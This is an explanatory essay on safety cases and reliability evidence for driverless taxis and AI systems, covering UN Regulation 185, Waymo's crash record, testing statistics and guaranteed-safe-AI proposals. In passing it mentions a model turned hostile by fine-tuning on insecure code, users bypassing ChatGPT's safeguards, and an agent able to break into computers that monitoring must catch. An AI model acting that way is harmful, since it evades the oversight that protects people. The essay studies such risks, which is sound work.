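7. Operation outside the context. The company shows that the taxi can recognise the limits of its approved conditions, cross them safely and reduce the risk beyond them. If it starts to snow, the taxi must notice and find a safe place to stop.
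8. Verification. The company decides how to check the taxi, justifies the choice of tests and carries them out.

The engineers repeat some of these steps as they work down from the whole taxi to its parts. At each level, they must show directly that the taxi meets a safety requirement, break the requirement down into more detailed ones for the level below, or do both.

The seventh stage is the most distinctive because a driverless taxi has to detect for itself when conditions have changed, while a conventional machine can usually rely on its operator for this. Waymo's repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes shows how hard such changes can be to detect.

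SACE also leaves out several things a regulator would want to know. It covers only work done before deployment, and it refers developers to a separate York method for components that use machine learning. It concentrates on one system at a time, although a fleet can be dangerous in ways that a single taxi is not. For example, if a phone network fails and 50 taxis each pull over safely, together they may block an ambulance.

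SACE also depends on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues consider this extremely difficult to define, because people may tolerate less risk from a machine than from a human driver and because autonomy may introduce new risks while reducing old ones. A developer could therefore follow all eight stages perfectly and still disagree with the public about whether the taxi should be on the road.

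### The UN rules on automated driving

Safety cases are now part of international car regulation. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum voted twice on identical rules because two international agreements with different members govern vehicle standards.

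The legal effect of the rules depends on which agreement they fall under. Under the 1958 Agreement they are UN Regulation 185, and a manufacturer with an approval from one participating country can sell the vehicle in the others. Under the 1998 Agreement they are Global Technical Regulation 26, which takes effect in a country only once that country writes it into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the United States, China, Canada, the EU, Japan and the UK among those that voted for the global technical regulation. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

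The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 Agreement about Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the members object, and any member may decline to apply it.

| Place | Legal position | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan, South Korea and other members of the 1958 Agreement | Regulation 185 binds members that have not opted out | Expected at the end of January 2027 |
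| China | Its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026 | New types from 1 July 2027; all types from 1 July 2028 |
| Canada | Not bound until it changes its own standards | No date yet |
| United States | Not bound; the regulator is updating voluntary guidance | No date yet |

The EU already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The law firm Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the US government will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and safety management. Waymo's American taxis will therefore remain subject to self-certification, recalls and any permits that states require.

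#### What a manufacturer must show

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is a set of audited procedures for finding, reducing and tracking hazards over a product's life. These duties also extend to suppliers and software developers, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). For example, a manufacturer that buys its cameras from another firm needs a way to learn that the firm has changed the lens.

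The manufacturer must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Each method makes up for weaknesses in the others. A simulator can run a million near-collisions overnight but may misrepresent how a wet road reflects headlights, so the rules require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible and to explain the simulators' limitations. A track allows testing with real brakes in real rain, but little happens there unexpectedly. Unexpected events are common on public roads, though the dangerous ones are too rare and too risky to wait for.

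The safety case combines this evidence into an argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It must describe the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, including places, road types, speeds, weather, lighting and other traffic. Sidley quotes a requirement from the January draft that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". If the vehicle cannot avoid a collision, it must try to reduce the severity.

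After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles. Sandhu and colleagues explain that it must report critical events promptly, send follow-up reports within 30 days where the rules require them, and submit safety data every year. These events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the approved conditions. The vehicle must record safety data and allow someone to disable its automated driving remotely.

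The rules also assume that a vehicle will not learn by itself on the road in ways that change how it drives, so the authority never has to approve software that keeps learning in use.

#### What the authority checks

The approval authority assesses whether the manufacturer's test methods and evidence are suitable, and it may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. A sensible authority would choose some of those tests itself. If the manufacturer claims in its safety case that its driverless taxi stops for school buses, the authority could test it with a bus the manufacturer has never seen.

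But the authority will often have no pass mark to apply. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, supported adopting the global technical regulation but told NHTSA that parts of the draft were too vague to enforce.

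Its main example is the requirement that a vehicle drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The alliance points out that the draft does not define this driver or explain how to measure one. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can tell for itself whether its product complies.

Draft guidance leaves the choice of method to manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the careful driver as a general concept for comparison, and manufacturers must explain how they apply it. One company might compare its crash rate with that of sober local drivers. Another might model an attentive driver and check whether that driver would have avoided each simulated crash. The two methods could give different results for the same taxi, and the guidance treats neither as better. The forum may not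 adopt the guidance until March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

The benchmark is useful even without a number. The average driver's record includes crashes by drunk or sleeping drivers, so a taxi that is 10% safer than average may still be worse than a careful driver. The UN standard therefore appears stricter than the early-release standard in RAND's calculation.

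The alliance makes a weaker objection to the ban on causing collisions, arguing that no vehicle can meet such an absolute standard because sensors get blocked and other road users behave unpredictably. But the ban covers only collisions the taxi causes, so a taxi that another car hits from behind would not breach it. The objection is stronger when a hidden fault in the taxi causes the collision, because no manufacturer can promise that a vehicle has no hidden faults.

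The alliance also complains that the rules regulate a company's internal processes, down to the qualifications of people who work on simulators. It argues that a process does not establish a minimum level of safety. This is true, since a company with excellent procedures can still build an unsafe car. But road tests alone can't establish very low crash rates without enormous mileage, so an authority needs other reasons to trust the results, such as the competence of the people who built the simulator.

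The draft's threshold for reporting an injury was medical attention, which the alliance thought could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Too many trivial reports could hide the important ones, but an authority that waits for serious injuries learns about a fault late.

Near misses may help in assessing safety. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested possible warning signs on a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, this measure ranks the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. However, normal driving is far more common than crashes, so even a good measure may raise many false alarms.

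One open question, raised by Britain, is what a vehicle should do when the remote help it expects doesn't arrive. Japan has raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Engineers may be unable to reproduce such a system's mistake or trace its cause. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts generally agree that Regulation 185 can apply to these systems without special treatment, but Japan wants to explore whether the rules or the guidance need changes. In the school-bus example, an end-to-end taxi might have no separate step at which it recognises the signals. The company could then test claim 1.1 as a whole but would have trouble testing claims 1.1.1 and 1.1.2 separately.

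### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

General-purpose models have no single use for a safety case to cover, but Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed the method for the most capable of them. It divided a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state how safe the system must be, a requirement that SACE leaves others to set. At the time, Buhl and colleagues thought it was still largely unclear what a safety case for these models would look like.

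Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) suggested arguments developers could use to show that a model won't cause a catastrophe. The simplest is that the model isn't capable of causing one. If it is capable, the developer can argue that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well even without them. The paper also considered relying on the judgement of other AI systems, once people have good reason to trust them.

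These arguments need different evidence, and some are more likely than others to stop holding as agents become more capable. An agent that cannot break into a protected computer needs no safeguard against that danger, but its successor may be able to do so. The developer must then show that monitoring would catch an attempt, or that the agent wouldn't make one, and both are harder to test than inability. A developer that relied on inability for one model may have to write a largely new argument for the next.

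The idea of safety cases spread quickly. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches and templates. OpenAI addressed the development stage in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company introduced safety cases more widely and required a review both before a model moves from research to staff use and before its release.

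#### What the established method adds

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from the field that developed safety cases, think AI researchers have adopted the name but left out much of the method. Buhl, Clymer and their colleagues justified safety cases partly by citing their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if AI developers use those industries' techniques.

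The paper's main criticism is that much of the AI literature concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and keep revising it until the product goes out of service. The paper gives the example of aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A test such as firing birds at an engine is only one part of the argument that the engine is safe.

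A full safety case for an AI model would therefore also cover the developer's earlier choices, such as removing dangerous material about weapons from the training data or rejecting a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to follow. The developer would also state who monitors the model after release and what would make the developer withdraw it.

The comparison with aircraft is limited, however, because engineers can calculate how a thicker blade will affect an engine, but nobody can calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's behaviour. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, training a model on insecure code unexpectedly made it hostile on unrelated subjects. Evidence about how a model was developed is still useful, but it may support a safety claim less strongly than it would in aviation, and developers will depend more on tests of the finished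 model.

Another complaint is that some published examples lack an argument connecting the evidence to the safety claim. One template for cyber risk goes straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Suppose the evidence is that the model failed 50 hacking exercises. A reader needs to know whether the exercises resemble real attacks, whether the testers gave the model good tools, and whether it could have succeeded with more attempts, but a developer that gives no argument can skip these questions.

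Feakins and colleagues also oppose splitting the case into parts, such as a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They disagree with a suggestion in the literature that arguments about a company's organisation and culture suit only less capable systems. They think a more capable and opaque model may depend more on the competence of the people around it.

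Some AI researchers reject safety cases altogether. One objection is that writing an argument for safety harms a developer's thinking and takes time better spent gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case requires developers to gather evidence about risk throughout development. Bowen and colleagues worried that a developer might present one convincing case and then stop testing. That would also misuse the method, since engineers are supposed to update the case whenever they learn something new. Both replies describe how safety cases are meant to be used, but the cases companies submit to a regulator may not follow the method.

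*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and colleagues, offers a more complete structure, in which a safety case should be balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social and technical parts of the argument. A grounded case follows established safety engineering practices, including attention to where and how people use the system. The case for a software agent in an accounts department would therefore cover the model, the payment limits, the staff who approve exceptions and the suppliers who lose money if the agent makes a mistake.

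This makes the scope problem easier to manage. A developer can hardly argue that a general-purpose agent is safe for everything, but it can argue that the agent cannot pay more than $500 without approval. A company that deploys the agent can then use this claim in the safety case for its own accounts department. If the company raises the limit to $50,000, it has to write a new argument.

### Paper exercises and confirmation bias

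The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a hot pipe. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, which should have identified this danger but did not.

Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had become a paper exercise. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The safety case may have made matters worse by giving people the impression that someone had dealt with the risks.

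A developer could easily produce a similar exercise for a software agent. It could write 300 pages, mostly copied from the previous model's safety case, and note that millions of people had used that model without a disaster. The reviewer might have only two weeks to read it.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but use shorter documents that the people who operate the aircraft could understand and help write. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what might go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases. They also point out that some AI researchers have since recommended using risk cases alongside safety cases, although Haddon-Cave meant them as a replacement.

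Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format itself encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. In her view, they should try to show that it is unsafe. On this account, Nimrod's engineers failed partly because they set out to document a conclusion that everyone already accepted.

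Defeaters are the usual answer to Leveson, because the developer has to search for reasons the case might fail. But the people who choose the claims often choose the defeaters too, and they may include only doubts they can answer. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking for every failed test as well as the successful ones, and by having people who gain nothing from approval look for more defeaters. It could also require the developer to state in advance which results would make it withdraw a claim. If the taxi company has promised to withdraw claim 1.1.1 after two missed signals, it will find it harder to explain away the second.

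Leveson also complained that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or advice on how to write them, rather than data on whether they worked. Such data is hard to collect because industries often adopt safety cases after a disaster, along with other reforms. For example, Britain introduced them offshore just after giving responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, so either change could have caused a later fall in accidents.

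Major disasters are also too rare to show much about whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average. Even if nothing improves, it has a 37% chance of getting through the next 20 years without one. If safety cases halve the risk, that chance rises only to 61%, so 20 years without a disaster would be weak evidence that they had worked. Driverless taxis may eventually allow a better comparison, because minor collisions are much more common. From 2027, some countries will also require safety cases while others rely on self-certification. Researchers would still have to allow for differences in roads, traffic and companies.

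## Operating records and mathematical guarantees

A safety case can be persuasive without an estimate of how often the system will fail. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that this isn't enough for dangerous AI systems. They want developers to provide quantitative guarantees, so that society can decide how many accidents of each severity it will accept per year. They point out that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

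A developer can get such a number by counting failures over a long period of use, or try to prove mathematically that certain failures are impossible. Counting works even for a neural network that nobody understands, but it takes a great deal of use to show that failures are rare. A proof can cover every possible input, but it applies to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

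### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose that a system fails with probability *R* on each task, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The probability that it completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *R*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*Rn*). To claim with confidence *C* that the failure rate is below *R*, the developer needs this probability to be no more than 1 − *C*, which means that

*n* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

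At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the developer needs about 3/*R* tasks without a failure.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this formula to driverless cars in a 2016 report for RAND. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause deaths less often than this, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take over 12 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same claim about injuries would need 4 million miles without a reported injury.

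275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. After one death the company would need 435 million miles, and after two it would need 578 million. Even then, it would have shown only that its cars are no more deadly than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the company would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of demonstrating any improvement.

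The same arithmetic applies to the software agent. About 3,000 tasks without a failure show that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. But if customers give it 10 million tasks a day, it could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. To show that it fails no more than once a day, the developer would need 30 million tasks without a failure, which would cost $300 million at $10 each.

These calculations assume that the test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks the system will handle in use. Running the same 30 tasks a hundred times does not give 3,000 independent results. The assumption also fails when people attack a system, since an attacker who finds a request that works will keep using it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

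### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), two NASA engineers considered systems that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of a system that just meets this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but one failure would still be too few to estimate the failure rate well.

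Butler and Finelli also examined ways to reduce the testing, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If this trend had continued, the program would have met the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would have taken about 340,000 years, because bugs appear less often as a program improves.

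Another approach is to install a backup. If each of two sensors misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss only one pedestrian in 100 million. But if 1% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as fog, the rate rises to about one in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers cannot establish independence by experiment at the failure rates aircraft need, because they would have to wait for failures that almost never happen.

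Testing is faster for systems that receive few inputs in normal use. If a program handles one input a day and a computer can test one every tenth of a second, the million years of testing take 16 months. The mammogram reader is somewhat similar, since a computer can process a hospital's yearly images in a few hours. But somebody also has to find out which of the women had cancer, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking answers often takes longer than producing them.

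In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly found that testing, extrapolation, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice, even in combination, could not establish the very low failure rates that some critical software needs. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but notes that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

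Road deaths are more common than the failures aircraft engineers worry about. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, the American rate is about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. A large taxi fleet can therefore eventually measure its death rate, but a company planning its first launch cannot.

### Combining prior evidence with the record

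The formula above doesn't account for anything the company knew before it began counting, and it doesn't give the probability that the cars are safe. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%. Someone with good reason to think the cars are dangerous could still doubt their safety after such a record.

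Bayesian methods start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as results arrive. No engineer can honestly state a probability for every possible rate. She might be able to say only that she is 80% confident the rate is below some target. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior consistent with that partial belief and uses the one least favourable to the safety claim.

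Suppose a company wants to show that its taxis have a death rate below the human rate *p*. From its earlier tests and analyses, it has confidence *θ* that the true rate is at most *ε*, a tenth of the human rate. The least favourable prior puts the rate at exactly *ε* if the company is right and just above *p* if it is wrong, because a taxi slightly worse than a human driver is the hardest bad taxi to detect. After *n* miles without a death, the company's confidence that its taxis are safer than human drivers is at least

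*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)]

| Confidence before driving (*θ*) | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Good prior evidence can therefore spare a company most of the driving, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also finds that it could reduce the testing to a feasible level. But a company that begins with 95% confidence needs no miles. The method prevents the company from choosing a convenient prior to fit its partial belief, but it doesn't check whether that belief is reasonable. A regulator would have to ask why the company chose 90% and not 50%, and the company would have to justify its choice with the simulations, track tests and design analysis in its safety case.

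Researchers first developed the method for systems such as nuclear protection equipment, where any failure is serious and the operating record must contain none. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to road tests in which some failures occur.

Operating records can mislead if they count failures without recording their type. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can override a driverless car's plan, such as by braking. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. A log that recorded only the total of four errors would not show how many were of the dangerous kind. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions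 even when engineers try to use it cautiously. Some errors are also hard to identify. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, engineers must reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to learn whether the braking was necessary.

A limited record without failures can still justify a small expansion in use. The earlier rule that *n* hours without a failure give even odds of another *n* comes from a simple Bayesian calculation, which puts the chance of *m* more at *n*/(*n* + *m*). After 10 million miles without a failure, a fleet would have a 91% chance of completing the next million without one, but only a 1% chance of completing the next billion. Salako and Muhammad describe a more careful version of this idea, "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with few cars and adds more as the record grows.

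### Whether old miles count after an update

A company that changes its software has, strictly speaking, no operating record for the new version. Discarding the miles driven on the old version seems wasteful if the update only corrects a map, but counting them all means assuming that the update made nothing worse. Salako and Muhammad describe an extension of conservative Bayesian inference that uses the earlier record on the assumption that the change was an improvement. The company needs evidence for that assumption, since Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update that was presumably meant to improve the cars' predictions.

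Waymo combines all its software versions in its safety statistics. It argues that separating the miles by version would make the comparisons less precise, and that recent versions account for most of the miles. But a combined record can hide a sudden decline in safety. If a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 250 million miles, and a new version doubles that rate over the next 20 million miles, the combined rate rises only to 0.72.

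Waymo now drives enough to report some results by version. It drove about 50 million miles from April to June 2026, or about 4 million a week. Human drivers in its cities have 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. Waymo could therefore show that a new version was safer on this measure after about 14 million miles without such a crash, which is less than a month of driving. To show that the version also had a lower death rate than the national one, Waymo would have to keep it in use unchanged for well over a year. A regulator could therefore ask for separate injury figures for each major release.

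### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's record is the largest body of evidence on how safely an autonomous system operates among the public. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. The study divided the crashes into eleven types, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes.

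The serious-injury result rested on very few events. At the human rate Waymo now uses, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes over that distance, so an 85% reduction means Waymo's cars had about two. With counts this small, the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 40% to 98%.

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals are slightly too narrow because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

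| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

These figures include crashes that were not the taxi's fault. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, from an expected 169 to 88. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably in part because a taxi that drives carefully can still be hit from behind.

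The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so an average driver would have a 15% chance of having none. The evidence from Los Angeles is stronger, because Waymo also had none there and human drivers would have had about ten.

#### Disputes about the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human rate from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It counts only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Location matters because human rates vary so much, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate is only slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, yet it can report a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in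 Phoenix.

Small differences in definition can also distort the comparison. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A researcher who compared a taxi's crashes per mile with the first figure would make a taxi that is as safe as the average human driver look twice as dangerous. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both its taxis and human drivers.

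Waymo also adjusts the injury-crash rate for human drivers upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment uses a national estimate that may be wrong for any one city, but Waymo finds almost the same reduction in airbag crashes, for which it makes no such adjustment.

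Critics can object that the average driver is an easier standard than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober drivers. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly answers the objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population. The reduction was 90% compared with the newest human-driven cars, but people who drive new cars are not necessarily careful drivers.

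*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with professional ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than those drivers, but its rival Cruise's cars crashed significantly more often. The data covered only about 1 million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, but the results are a good reason not to treat Waymo's record as evidence about driverless cars in general.

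#### Routes, authorship and deaths

The record applies only to the places and conditions in which the taxis drove. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the taxis use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five cities gets much snow. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles and its trouble with closed lanes led to a recall. It also does not adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. The comparison therefore understates Waymo's safety if its taxis drive more at night than other cars do, and overstates it if they drive less.

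Waymo employees wrote the main studies. Even the first Swiss Re study, which covered 3.8 million miles, shares three of its six authors with Waymo's own papers. This is a reason to be cautious about the results but not to dismiss them. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, including minor ones, and the company publishes the crash identifiers, mileage and benchmark data so that other researchers can repeat the calculations. The mileage is harder to check because it comes from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types for all driverless operators without using mileage. It therefore cannot estimate how often the cars crash, but its results agree with Waymo's on which types have fallen most.

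A low average crash rate can also hide a serious danger. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that people also care about negligent driving and about risks that move from one group to another. A fleet might save many drunk drivers while endangering children getting off school buses, and its total would still look excellent. Waymo's separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all show reductions above 80%, which is somewhat reassuring. But crash statistics omit a taxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

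Nobody can yet say whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo has driven close to the 275 million miles in the RAND report, but at the national rate only about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare deaths and does not report them separately. Its serious-injury category, which includes deaths, contains about three crashes, so very few can have been fatal. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurately the simulator represents other road users.

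Waymo uses a safety case to decide, before each release, whether its cars are safe enough. It treats the operating record as a check on whether the safety case was right, and does not claim that the statistics themselves show the cars are safe enough. This seems the proper use of an operating record. A regulator cannot require hundreds of millions of driverless miles before allowing any driverless driving, but it can make each expansion depend on the results of the last one.

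### Guaranteed safe AI

Some failures are so serious that no one should wait for enough of them to happen to estimate their rate. For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which would rely on a mathematical model of the system's effects rather than on tests alone. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The verifier may prove that a violation is impossible or put an upper limit on its probability.

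The difficulty depends on what the developer wants to guarantee, as two examples show.

| Part | An agent must not pay over $500 without approval | A chatbot must not give harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How the payment system and approval records work | How people act on advice, and what happens to them |
| Safety specification | No payment above $500 unless a valid approval exists | A mathematical definition of harm |
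| Verifier | A program that checks a proof about the payment software | A way to predict the effects of every answer |

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the problem in the second example. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the developer would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

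"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where the developer has none, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. In between are learned simulators that nobody can inspect and models that human experts have fully checked. Specifications range from the judgement of a panel of people to a complete description of everything humans want. A developer can combine different levels in one system, for example by describing a taxi's brakes very precisely and the behaviour of pedestrians only roughly.

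The main objection to mathematical guarantees is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a million and 10,000 steps, that is 99%. The developer must still justify that error rate. Doing so by testing would take about 3 million steps without a modelling error, so the guarantee would depend on the same arithmetic as an operating record.

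Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must predict the world well, so an adequate model must be possible. This is less convincing, because causing damage takes less knowledge than ruling it out. An arsonist can burn down a house without knowing how the fire will spread, while a fire inspector has to consider every route it might take.

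Their best reply is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An inspector can then challenge a particular assumption, such as how fast a pedestrian can move.

One proposal for handling human behaviour is to list everything a person might do and check the system against all of it, without predicting which they will do. This avoids false precision but can make the guarantee impractical. A pedestrian one metre from a taxi's path could step into it in half a second, before the taxi has begun to brake. A taxi guaranteed never to hit anyone who might do this would have to crawl past every busy pavement. Engineers therefore have to decide, without a proof, which movements are reasonable to expect.

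### What software developers can now prove

Proofs about ordinary software used to be too expensive for most companies. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. AI has greatly reduced the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

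The project began with existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Software turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program would not crash on any input below a certain size, and Claude then wrote a proof for a separate program to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover all inputs under 64 megabytes for 239 test programs. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so they could not all be tested.

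Trying to write proofs also exposed faults that testing had missed. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology site, reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs and prepared fixes for them. One bug meant that certain inputs could make libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, write beyond its allotted memory. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, far more than people could read. Someone who trusts the program that checks the proofs needs to read only the statements they prove.

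Those statements are fairly narrow, because they concern crashes, memory errors and failures of the program's built-in checks. A library that calculated the wrong answer without crashing could still satisfy them. They also apply to programs compiled for a mathematical model of RISC-V chips and the Linux operating system. A laptop with a different kind of chip would run different compiled code, and a real chip might not behave exactly like the model.

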